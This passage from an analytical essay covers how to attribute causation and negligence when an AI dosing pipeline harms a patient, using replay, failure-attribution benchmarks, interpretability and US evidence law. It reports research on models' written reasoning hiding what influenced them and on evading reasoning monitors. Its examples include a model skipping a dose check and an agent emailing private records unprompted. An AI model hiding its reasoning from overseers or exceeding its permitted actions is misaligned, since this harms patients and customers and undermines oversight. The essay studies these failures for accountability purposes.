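The shares are also assigned to errors, and connecting an error to a person or firm takes further evidence. The planning model's error has a 2/3 share, but the model itself cannot pay damages. Its developer may have trained it poorly, the integrator may have written confusing instructions, or both may have been careful.

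Fault depends on what people knew or should have known. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed. If the nurse was certain that the child weighed 44 kg, the degree of blame is zero. A degree of blame is not a legal finding of carelessness, though, and a lawyer might reply that the nurse should have noticed that the scale displayed pounds. If the nurse did know this, but trusted the camera and reasonably believed that the model skipped the check once in 100 runs, the nurse would have expected entering 44 kg to cause harm once in 100 times. The degree of blame is then 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, compared with a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

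Shapley shares may still help to divide damages. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) describes work by Ferey and Dehez, who applied these shares to cases where the damage one person causes depends on what others did earlier. Their results seemed to fit some past judgments. But *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that the method may assign more blame to whoever contributed more to a task. A court that sets percentages of fault has to consider conduct as well as causation.

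### Counterfactual replay

Arithmetic is enough to show what would have happened in the dosing case, but nobody can calculate by hand what a language model would have done with a different input. Counterfactual replay finds out by running the pipeline again with one element corrected. To test the wrong weight, an investigator would:

1. Use the trace to restore the pipeline to its state just before the nurse's entry.
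2. Change 44 kg to 20 kg and leave everything else alone.
3. Run all the later steps again, with a simulated pump.
4. Apply a fixed rule to the result, such as whether the pump delivered more than 500 mg.
5. Repeat the run many times with and without the correction, and compare how often harm follows.

*CausalFlow* (2026) applies a similar method to AI agents. It tries several corrections to each step and counts the step as causal if at least one turns failure into success. When it cannot run the later steps, it predicts their results, which is weaker evidence.

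*ReplayRCA* (2026) notes that a correction can prevent a failure without targeting its earliest cause. In the dosing case, cancelling the pump's instruction would save the child, even though the pump worked correctly.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes another way to misidentify the cause. Its method usually makes the model repeat a decision, without supplying the right answer, to see whether the outcome changes. But this also reruns every later step, and those steps may turn out differently. If the planning model skips the check in only one run in five, rerunning the pipeline from the camera's reading will usually prevent the harm, even if the camera misreads the label every time. The camera will then appear to be the cause of a failure in the planning model.

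Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome. When two steps jointly cause a failure, the method estimates Shapley shares instead. In an artificial test with two equally responsible steps, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45, which sum to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91. This is encouraging, but Shah planted the causes in the test, and in a real accident there are no known correct shares to compare with the estimates.

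Human decisions are harder to reproduce than software behavior. Replaying an incident with a corrected pipeline can show that a warning would have appeared, but not whether a tired approver would have read it.

### Why a model may not repeat itself

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely word. Using this setting and fixing the seed of the random-number generator is often not enough to make results repeatable, because computers round numbers as they calculate. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that people commonly assume these two steps are enough.

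For example, a computer that keeps three significant figures adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and still gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order of addition can therefore change a model's scores slightly, which can change the word it picks when two are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which the model writes "butter" instead of "eggs", and the rest of the text may then diverge.

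The order of the additions often depends on how busy the server is, because providers process several customers' requests in one batch and the size of the batch affects how the computer groups the additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes varying batch sizes as the largest source of nondeterminism. In principle, the planning model could have skipped the check because of how many other customers were using the same server.

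One remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. SGLang, a program for running language models, can now do this. Hardware and numerical precision also affect whether results can be repeated. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Results were almost perfectly repeatable with 32-bit numbers but considerably less stable with BF16, a common 16-bit format. An investigator should therefore use the same model version, hardware, precision and settings as in the accident. Shah achieved exact replays with a fixed seed and a local model that handled one request at a time, but customers of a commercial provider may not be able to set these conditions.

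Even an exact replay does not fully establish which error caused the harm. Correcting the weight changes the model's input, which may alter its later choices, and the result of a single corrected run could be due to chance. The investigator therefore needs to know how often the corrected pipeline causes harm.

### From replays to a probability of causation

In a simpler example, the pipeline has no maximum-dose check, the camera reads the label correctly, and the wrong weight is the only known error. The planning model sometimes detects the wrong weight and stops. It also sometimes makes a mistake of its own when the weight is right.

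Suppose that harm follows in 92 of 100 replays with the wrong weight, and in 3 of 100 after correction. The probability of causation is the chance that the wrong weight was necessary for the harm, given that the harm occurred:

(0.92 − 0.03) / 0.92 ≈ 0.97

This easily meets the civil standard of more likely than not. If harm still followed in 60 of 100 corrected replays, the result would be very different:

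(0.92 − 0.60) / 0.92 ≈ 0.35

The wrong weight would still make harm more likely, but the claimant could not show from these figures that it probably caused this injury. The probability that the error caused the injury exceeds 0.5 only if the error more than doubles the risk. US courts already use this reasoning in toxic substance cases. According to the American Law Institute's draft, they have generally let a jury find causation when exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease.

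The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **The replays resemble the accident.** They must use the same model and conditions, and differ from one another only in the weight and in chance.
- **The correction never causes harm.** In other words, no run that was safe with the wrong weight would have become harmful with the right one. Without this assumption, formulas in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) give a range instead of a single figure. In the first example it is 0.97 to 1, and in the second 0.35 to 0.43, so the legal result does not change. It could change if harm followed in 47 to 53 of the corrected replays.
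- **There are enough replays.** A result of 60 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 69%. At 50%, the probability of causation in the second example would be 0.46, still just below the standard.

If the model's choices are truly random, there may be no fact about what it would have done in one particular corrected run. For such systems, *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) replaces the second assumption with a weaker one, that the error never lowers the chance of harm, and derives ranges for a related probability. If the corrected run were an entirely new random draw, the chance that it would have been harmless would be 0.97 in the first example and 0.40 in the second, both within the ranges above.

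The trace can also improve on these averages. The American Law Institute's draft warns against treating a doubled risk as a fixed threshold, because ruling out other causes can make the remaining one more likely. Suppose the planning model made an arithmetic mistake in most of the 60 harmful replays, but the trace shows that its arithmetic was correct in the accident. The wrong weight is then more likely to have caused the harm than 0.35 suggests. The size of the increase depends on whether the model would also have calculated correctly with the right weight.

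## What automated log analysis and interpretability can show

Counterfactual replay works best when the investigator already has a suspected cause. The dosing case has only three, but an AI agent's log can run to more than a hundred steps, and testing a correction to each would be slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore tried to automate failure attribution, which means identifying which component made the decisive error and at which step. Others work on interpretability, which aims to explain a model's output from its internal workings.

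### The Who&When benchmark

Much of the work on failure attribution builds on Who&When, a set of 184 failure logs introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The logs come from 127 teams of AI agents that failed to answer practical questions. An algorithm designed 126 of the teams, and people designed the other one.

Three experts labelled each log with the agent most to blame and the step at which it made the "decisive error". Let Z(τ) equal 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run after someone corrects one mistake. The mistake is decisive if:

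Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the experts blame the earliest.

Who&When's definition of a decisive error looks like the but-for test, but the two can give different answers. The definition keeps the steps before the correction unchanged and adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". Read literally, it would make the nurse's entry the decisive error in the dosing case, because that error came first and the child would have received 300 mg with the right weight and no later mistakes. The but-for test leaves the other errors in place, so it identifies the skipped check instead. A Who&When label is therefore better evidence of where a run first went wrong than of legal cause.

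Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model, mainly GPT-4o, as the judge. The model read the whole log at once, or read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or did a binary search, repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages their results across both kinds of team and across tests where the judge was and wasn't given the right answer to the original question.

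| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No single method was best at identifying both the agent and the step. Reading the whole log helped the judge compare the agents but made it worse at finding the step. Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer, and approached zero for the longest, which had 93 to 130 steps. The judge did better when it was given the right answer, which is encouraging for injury cases because a doctor can usually tell an investigator what the dose should have been.

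The methods did better on groups of failures, where all three correctly identified which agent in the human-designed team made the most decisive errors. Such a result could help a firm decide which component to repair, but it would not establish what went wrong in one patient's infusion.

### How accurate the newer methods are

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent scores on Who&When. Its method uses a language model to map which steps relied on information from earlier ones. It then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces each problem's source and effects, and estimates which correction would have made the run succeed.

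In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings. Another agent compared it with a second table but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so the team reported five shared films instead of six. The method attributed the error to the comparison rather than the retrieval because the retrieved table contained the missing film.

With a model called GLM-5.2 as the judge, DeFA named the right agent in 72.3% of the logs and the right step in 52.7%. Newer models account for part of the improvement over 2025. With GLM-5.2, the best of the three original methods found the right step 31.5% of the time, up from 14.2% with GPT-4o. The rest of the gain came from DeFA's own design. (The 2026 figures pool all the logs, while those in the table above give the two kinds of team equal weight, so the comparison is approximate.)

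Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark of 12,326 failures. Its creators injected an error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known without relying on anyone's opinion (*ReCast*, 2026). In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model to rank the steps in a log by the words and word fragments they contain. It found the right step in 90.9% of the 6,257 text logs. The same method scored only 27.1% on TraceElephant, a set of 218 failures that arose naturally, but still beat the other methods in the comparison.

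Part of that drop occurred because a TraceElephant log has about 27 steps to choose from on average, compared with about six in Who&When Pro, and because there were fewer logs to train on. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that injected errors can leave clues that a real error would not, which is a more serious problem.

In all but one of the 311 Who&When Pro logs examined from an agent that plays text games, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error, because of how the benchmark's creators had resumed the run. Choosing the last step with any reasoning located the error with 99.7% accuracy. A program that read each step without comparing it with any other found the error every time.

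Xu and Gao then trained language models on the benchmark's labels. The trained models scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. A firm that bought the highest-scoring tool could therefore get one that had mainly learned how the benchmark was made.

The same study compared judges on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes both kinds of failure and reveals each log one turn at a time. GPT-4.1 and a program that used only the words of the current turn each scored 50.3% overall. GPT-4.1 scored 54.5% on the natural failures alone, and the program scored 20.0%.

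| Benchmark | Failures | Method | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Who&When | 184 natural | DeFA | 52.7% |
| AFTraj, natural part | 55 natural | GPT-4.1 | 54.5% |
| TraceElephant | 218 natural | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro, sample | 300 injected | DeFA | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, all text logs | 6,257 injected | RecordRoute | 90.9% |

Natural failures matter most for accidents, and the best methods find the exact step of the error in only about half of them. These methods can still help an investigator choose what to replay. DeFA came within three steps of the labelled error in 71.7% of the Who&When logs, which would save a good deal of reading.

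For liability, identifying the right component may matter more than identifying the right step, because the component can be traced to its developer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that identifying the component is also easier, since a judge can choose the wrong step and still identify the right agent. The type of error is harder to identify. Even on the injected failures, DeFA classified it correctly at most 41% of the time, so DeFA would be unreliable for determining whether the dosing pipeline had misread the label or reasoned badly about it.

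Who&When also covers only errors by AI agents, so a nurse or a camera could not be the answer. *POIROT* (2026) describes a test closer to the dosing case. Its researchers planted errors in a simulated clinical team, such as a doctor agent misreporting a patient's pain, a sensor reporting a false deficit, and a parent pressing for more treatment sessions than the protocol allowed. A method has to classify each of seven possible sources as at fault or not. That gives 2⁷ = 128 possible answers, so a random guess has a less than 0.8% chance of being correct.

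### How far human experts agree

The labels on natural failures are human judgments. The three Who&When experts spent 84.3 hours labeling 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain. When they voted on one another's uncertain labels, they still disagreed about some of them. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed.

Having experts agree on one label makes it possible to score an automated judge, but it hides their disagreement. If two experts blamed different steps for good reasons and one later gave way, a judge that agreed with that expert's original view would be marked wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids this with a benchmark that accepts several perspectives on the same failure.

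People may agree more when the categories are broad. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers independently sorted 30 failed robot runs into planning, navigation and manipulation failures. All three agreed on six of the seven planning failures. That sample is tiny. The reviewers also had recordings of a physical robot, and a missed grasp may have been easier to recognise than a subtle mistake in a long conversation.

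In a lawsuit, each side would probably hire its own expert, and the experts wouldn't have to agree. Naming several possible steps might therefore be more honest than naming one. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) uses a statistical method that returns a set of steps calibrated to include the error at a chosen rate. A court could interpret "one of these four steps, with 90% coverage" more easily than a single answer with no error rate, provided that the failures used for calibration resembled the accident.

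### What a model's written reasoning reveals

If the planning model wrote out its reasoning, an investigator might find a sentence such as "a nurse has already confirmed this order, so no check is needed". That would suggest why the model skipped the maximum-dose check. However, a model's written reasoning may omit what influenced its decision, or give a reason that had no effect on it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note containing the supposed answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%, so the reasoning left out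 a known influence in most cases.

These were artificial hints, and the models did not need to write anything down to use them. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), used ordinary questions instead. They asked models to compare two things and then reversed the question, to find models that repeatedly answered yes to both versions and made up a justification each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The two studies measure different failures, so the low rate in the second does not offset the high rate in the first.

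Written reasoning is likely to be more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) supports this. But comparing 660 mg with a 500 mg limit is easy, so the planning model could decide to skip the check without writing down why.

An investigator should therefore treat the sentence about the nurse as a lead and test it by replay. If the model runs the check when the prompt no longer mentions a nurse's confirmation, the stated reason was probably genuine. If the reasoning does not mention the check, the investigator can infer very little from the omission.

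### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. To build one for the dosing case, researchers could run the planning model on thousands of orders, record its activations, and train the probe to tell orders above 500 mg from those below. They would then apply the probe to the activations from a replay of the accident.

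If the probe indicated "above 500 mg", the model's activations contained the information it needed. This would count against any claim that the model misunderstood the order and support a finding that it reasoned badly. But a model can represent a fact without using it, so the probe could not establish why the model went ahead.

A probe may also learn the wrong pattern. In the AFTraj comparison, Xu and Gao trained a probe on the activations of a language model as it read other agents' logs. The probe located 77.8% of the injected errors but only 30.9% of the natural ones. A probe for dangerous doses could fail in the same way if its developers trained it on tidy, invented orders and applied it to real ones. They would need to test it on real orders whose correct classification they already knew.

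### Attribution graphs and feature interventions

An attribution graph estimates how information passes through a model to a particular output. Researchers first train a substitute for parts of the model, built from "features" that each tend to respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They then run one prompt and draw arrows from each active feature to represent how strongly it raises or lowers other active features and the output.

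In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. In a case about a wrong calculation, this mismatch is a good reason not to rely on the model's own explanation.

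In a feature intervention, researchers test whether an arrow in the graph is real by changing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing its Texas features with California ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. In the dosing case, a researcher might find a feature that responds to excessive doses, strengthen it, and see whether the planning model now runs the check. If it did, that would be evidence that the feature can trigger the check, but it would not establish that the model skipped the check because the feature was weak.

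The graphs leave out much of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues reported that their best substitute model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. They correct for the differences when drawing a graph, but the corrections are themselves unexplained.

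The method's graphs are harder to interpret when the model skips a check than when it gets a sum wrong. The method takes as given which parts of the input the model attends to, so it cannot explain why the model overlooked the instruction to run the check. It also traces only the features that were active, and the model may have skipped the check because some feature was inactive.

### Tracing an output to training data

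Training data could help establish which firm introduced a flaw. Suppose a hospital software company fine-tuned the planning model on old orders, many of which showed staff bypassing the maximum-dose check. The model might have learned to do the same. If so, the fault would lie with whoever chose those orders, and the original developer would have a good defence.

The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspect orders and repeat the replay. That may be practical for a small fine-tuning set, but not for a large model's full training data. Influence functions take less computation. They estimate how the model's output would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight. They rely on approximations, and a behavior learned from thousands of similar examples may have no single influential source.

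Searching for matching text is simpler. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a model's training data that match its output word for word. Its creators caution that a match does not mean the passage caused the output. The search also requires access to the training data, which the institute publishes but most commercial developers do not, so an injured patient would probably need a court order before anyone could run one.

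### Separate components and end-to-end models

In the dosing pipeline, the camera's software passes a written value, 10 mg/ml, to the planning model. An investigator can check that value against the photograph of the label, and can also give the planning model the correct value and see what it does. The investigator can therefore separate the camera's error from the model's without examining the inside of either component.

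Suppose instead that one end-to-end model takes the photograph and the nurse's entry and directly sets the pump to 66 ml. It could have misread the label as 10 mg/ml and calculated 660 ÷ 10 = 66, or read 20 mg/ml correctly but mistakenly doubled the dose and calculated 1,320 ÷ 20 = 66. The log would be identical in both cases because the model never has to output the concentration it read.

In robotics, *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) recommends using logs, action sequences and key video frames to tell perception errors from planning errors. These records would often be enough to rule out a control or contact error, since video can show whether a gripper slipped. They are less useful when a single model handles both perception and planning, because it leaves no separate record of whether it recognised the object.

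An integrator could ask the end-to-end model to write down the concentration before setting the pump. This is easy and worth doing, but the model might write "20 mg/ml" and still act on some other value. With separate components, the planning model has no access to the photograph and can only use the value it receives.

A weakness of modular pipelines is that they can lose warnings between components. If the camera's software passes on "10" without a warning that the print was blurred, nothing in the planning model's input indicates that the print needs a second reading. An investigator who examined only that input might miss that the integrator had designed the interface to discard the warning.

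### Whether the law needs interpretability

Courts regularly decide whether a driver caused a collision without examining the driver's brain, and they ask what would have happened if the driver had behaved differently. This practice is the usual reply to the argument for interpretability that nobody can fairly assign blame for a decision they do not understand. Replaying an AI pipeline with changed inputs tests what would have happened more directly than a probe or a graph could.

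Replay can even help with the end-to-end model. The investigator could run it 100 times with the original photograph and 100 times with a sharp image of a correctly printed label. If overdoses fell from 90 to 5, misreading would be the likely explanation. If they fell only to 85, the model was probably making some other mistake. The investigator would learn which correction prevented the harm, though not what happened inside the model.

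Replay is less useful when the failure is too rare to reproduce, when two explanations predict the same behaviour for every input anyone can think of testing, or when the developer has withdrawn the model. Interpretability could help in the first two cases, but it also needs a copy of the model, and usually more access than replay does. A hospital can often rerun a commercial model through its ordinary connection, but only the developer can record activations or alter features.

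Negligence and defect claims also depend on how people tested the system, which failures they knew about, and which precautions they left out. Emails and test reports are better evidence of this than the model's activations. Interpretability would matter more if a developer had used it before the accident and found that its model tended to ignore dose limits, because that would show the developer knew of the danger.

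Good records and replay should be enough for most claims. Interpretability is best used to suggest which replays to run and to choose between explanations that replay cannot distinguish.

### Getting the analysis into evidence

Even a useful analysis must be admissible to count as evidence in court. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party calling an expert witness in a US federal court must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. Furman (2026) confirms in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule already covers an expert who relies on an AI tool.

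The law is less clear when no expert testifies. A hospital technician might run a failure attribution program and print its conclusion that the camera caused the failure, without knowing how the program works. In August 2025, the committee that drafts changes to the rules published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's standards to this kind of output.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026, after mixed public comments, the committee declined to advance it and revised the draft for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ, a group that represents corporate and defence lawyers, describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. According to Law360's *Judiciary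 Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI produced its output, unless there is other convincing proof of reliability. According to its explanatory note, a court should usually find an AI process unreliable if nobody can explain it, but an expert can overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

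Current failure attribution tools would have difficulty meeting that standard. One consideration in the note is whether the system has been validated in circumstances similar to the case, and a benchmark of injected errors is a poor match for a hospital accident. DeFA identifies the wrong step in almost half of natural failures. An expert could reasonably use it to decide where to look, then testify about the trace and the replays, which the other side's expert can check.

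Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead fill the gap by treating AI statements as hearsay, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Hearsay rules generally stop witnesses from repeating what another person told them, but they have many exceptions, which courts could use to admit the more trustworthy AI evidence. The committee took the opposite view, reasoning that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

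Even under Bellin's proposal, much of a trace might not be restricted. A statement is hearsay only if it is offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The family would offer the camera's reading of 10 mg/ml to prove that the pipeline got the concentration wrong, so the ordinary definition would not cover it. The restriction could still apply to the technician's printout, which attributes the error to the camera, because the printout matters only if its conclusion is true.

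The camera's developer might also allege that somebody fabricated the photograph of the vial with AI. Under a separate working draft, Rule 901(c), the developer would first need evidence of fabrication, and the hospital would then have to show that the photograph was more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee's reporter has suggested counting inconsistent timestamps, missing metadata and gaps in the chain of custody as such evidence. The hospital could answer much more easily if it had given an outside party a hash of the original photograph soon after the infusion.

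## Deciding who was negligent

A negligence claim requires proof that a person or firm failed to take reasonable care, not just that an error caused the harm. In the dosing case, the family would have to examine each error to find out whether the nurse, the hospital, the integrator or the developers had been careless.

### Foreseeable risks and the cost of avoiding them

People have to guard only against risks that a reasonable person in their position would foresee. A hospital that uses a language model to plan infusions can foresee that the model will sometimes ignore an instruction, even if nobody can predict which instruction or when.

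Nor does the law expect anyone to eliminate every foreseeable risk. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the balance as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, then leaving out the precaution is careless when:

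B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is better to treat P as the reduction in probability. Suppose a device that stops the pump at 500 mg would cost the hospital $20,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious overdose from 1.2% to 0.2%. If an overdose causes an average loss of $5 million, the device prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $50,000 a year. This is more than the device costs, so the hospital is careless if it doesn't use one. With the device in place, paying a second nurse $200,000 a year to recheck every infusion might cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%. That would prevent an expected loss of only $5,000 a year, so reasonable care would not require it.

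Such figures are rarely available in real cases, and juries usually decide what a reasonably careful person would have done without calculating anything. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin, an AI governance lawyer, points out that P is especially hard to estimate for AI because firms may keep failures in internal logs or behind confidentiality agreements. Htin would require deployers to report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Once a type of failure had appeared there often enough, firms could no longer claim it was unforeseeable.

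### What reasonable care asks of each role

**The user** must take care with the information and instructions they supply. Courts hold professionals to the standard of their profession, so they would expect more of the nurse than of a parent typing a child's weight into an app at home. If the scale displayed pounds and the form asked for kilograms, the nurse was probably careless. If the form asked only for "weight", the case against the nurse is weaker and the case against whoever designed the form is stronger.

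Relying on a sophisticated tool does not remove this duty. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that a doctor must understand a tool well enough to use it with care, and warns that professionals could otherwise disclaim their duties "by buying a fancier computer".

**The integrator** controls how the components fit together, including which units a form accepts and whether the camera's uncertainty about a blurred label is passed to the planning model. In the dosing case, the integrator may be the easiest party to criticise. Comparing 660 mg with a 500 mg limit takes one line of ordinary code, which could have run on every order, but the integrator let a language model's output determine whether the check ran.

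**The developer** has to test a component for foreseeable uses, tell customers about known weaknesses and respond when new ones appear. For the camera, testing would include smudged and curved labels. Htin argues that developers should have a continuing duty to fix flaws after release, because a software update costs far less than a car recall. Htin also thinks it costs less for a developer to make a model easy to oversee than for all its customers to compensate for an opaque one. This is convincing for a camera that could output a confidence score with each reading. It is less convincing for a large language model, because even its developer has limited means of explaining what it does.

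A developer might argue that it complied with a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. Htin would treat compliance as initial evidence of reasonable care and cites a Texas law with a similar defence. However, the Texas defence applies to enforcement by the state's attorney general, and the law does not let injured people sue. In ordinary negligence cases, following industry practice helps a defendant but is not conclusive. Hand held in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) that tugboat owners could be at fault for lacking working radios even though most of their competitors also lacked them.

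**The deployer** decides where the system operates, what it can access, and who checks it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example in which an employee asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer's complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the firm that built the application has set it to send messages without confirmation. The agent emails private information to the customer. The employee asked only for a draft and probably wasn't careless, but the employer and the firm may have been.

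### The approver's difficulty

Suppose the hospital had also required a pharmacist to approve every infusion. If the pharmacist approves 300 orders a day and the pipeline is nearly always right, they may stop looking closely and miss even an error that should be easy to catch, such as an order for 660 mg when the limit is 500 mg.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which people followed a guide robot during a simulated fire instead of using a clearly marked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. Attention also fades when people watch a reliable system for long periods. Before the crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021, the pilots did not notice for several minutes that a faulty automatic throttle was producing uneven thrust.

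The two examples make inattention foreseeable, which matters when a court considers whether the deployer should have relied on human approval at all. They don't indicate how often a pharmacist would approve a wrong dose.

Selbst identifies another problem that arises even when the approver pays full attention. Many AI tools are useful because they find patterns that people cannot see, so their users may be unable to tell when they are wrong. If a system reports a tumour that is invisible to the radiologist, looking harder at the scan will not show whether the system is right. Selbst argues that such errors are in practice unforeseeable to the user. Negligence law assigns liability only where more care could have prevented the harm, so Selbst expects injured people to lose these cases regularly. Htin uses Hand's formula to make a similar point, arguing that the burden of checking such a system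 approaches infinity.

The argument is strong for the invisible tumour and weak for the dosing case, where the approver only has to compare two numbers. It also applies better to individuals than to organisations. A radiologist cannot foresee which report will be wrong, but a hospital that knows one report in fifty is wrong can arrange a biopsy before surgery.

### The moral crumple zone

Even an approver with little real control may get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

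Htin's main example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide but did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, in 2023.

Htin concludes that requiring people to do oversight they cannot do reliably amounts to requiring them to breach their duty. Social workers who use risk-scoring software face a version of this problem. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the score and a child is hurt, and for the bias if they follow a biased score.

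Htin's conclusion overstates negligence law. The law requires reasonable care, so a pharmacist who did everything a careful pharmacist could do in the time available is not negligent. The greater danger is in how people apply the rule. Jurors who know the order was wrong may think the mistake was obvious, and if hospital policy requires pharmacists to "verify every output", the opposing lawyer can cite a standard that nobody met.

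Htin also criticises laws such as the EU's AI Act for requiring a human to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee the system. This is a little unfair to the Act, which mentions automation bias and requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not limit how many decisions an overseer can be asked to handle per hour.

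### Judging how the deployer designed the review

A better answer is to examine the review process as well as the reviewer. Under Htin's proposal, a deployer would be negligent if it relied on human approval without designing the task around what people can do. Htin recommends giving approvers something active to do. For example, a judge might have to enter their own reasoning before seeing a defendant's computer-generated risk score, and then reconcile the two if they differ. The system should also indicate when it is uncertain, and approvers should practise on cases where it fails.

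The hospital pharmacist could calculate the dose from the patient's chart before seeing the pipeline's figure. The hospital could also mix a few deliberately wrong orders into a training queue and count how many the pharmacists catch. If they miss four in ten and the hospital changes nothing, it will struggle to argue that their approval is a safeguard.

Htin writes that if a deployer skips such steps to save money and serious harm follows, its breach will be "mathematically evident". It would rarely be that simple, because slower review also imposes burdens that belong in B, including longer waits for treatment. The family would also have to show that a better review would probably have caught this error.

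### When a later mistake breaks the chain

Each party in a pipeline can argue that someone further along should have caught its error. Lawyers call that later failure an intervening cause. The earlier party usually remains liable, but not if the later failure breaks the chain of causation.

In the United States, much depends on whether the later event was one of the risks that made the earlier conduct careless. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medication had a seizure and drove into a roadworks site, injuring a worker. New York's highest court allowed a jury to hold the contractor liable because a proper barrier would have guarded against the risk of a car entering the site.

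The English case *Knightley v Johns* (1982) reached the opposite result. A careless driver overturned his car in a one-way tunnel. A police inspector forgot to close the tunnel, then told two officers to ride back through it against the traffic, and an oncoming car hit one of them. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector's mistakes had broken the chain of causation, so the first driver was not liable for the officer's injuries.

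If the camera's developer carelessly released software that misread labels, a pharmacist's inattention would probably not break the chain of causation. People often miss errors in automated work, which is one reason the developer needed to be careful. The developer would have a much better argument if it had warned the hospital about this type of label and told it to stop using the camera, and a manager had ignored the warning to save time.

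The same reasoning applies when the later error is the model's. A nurse who enters the wrong weight can still be liable when the planning model should have stopped the infusion, because a safety check that occasionally fails is an ordinary risk of that mistake. Courts have less need to find that the later error broke the chain of causation now that most can divide damages between careless parties.

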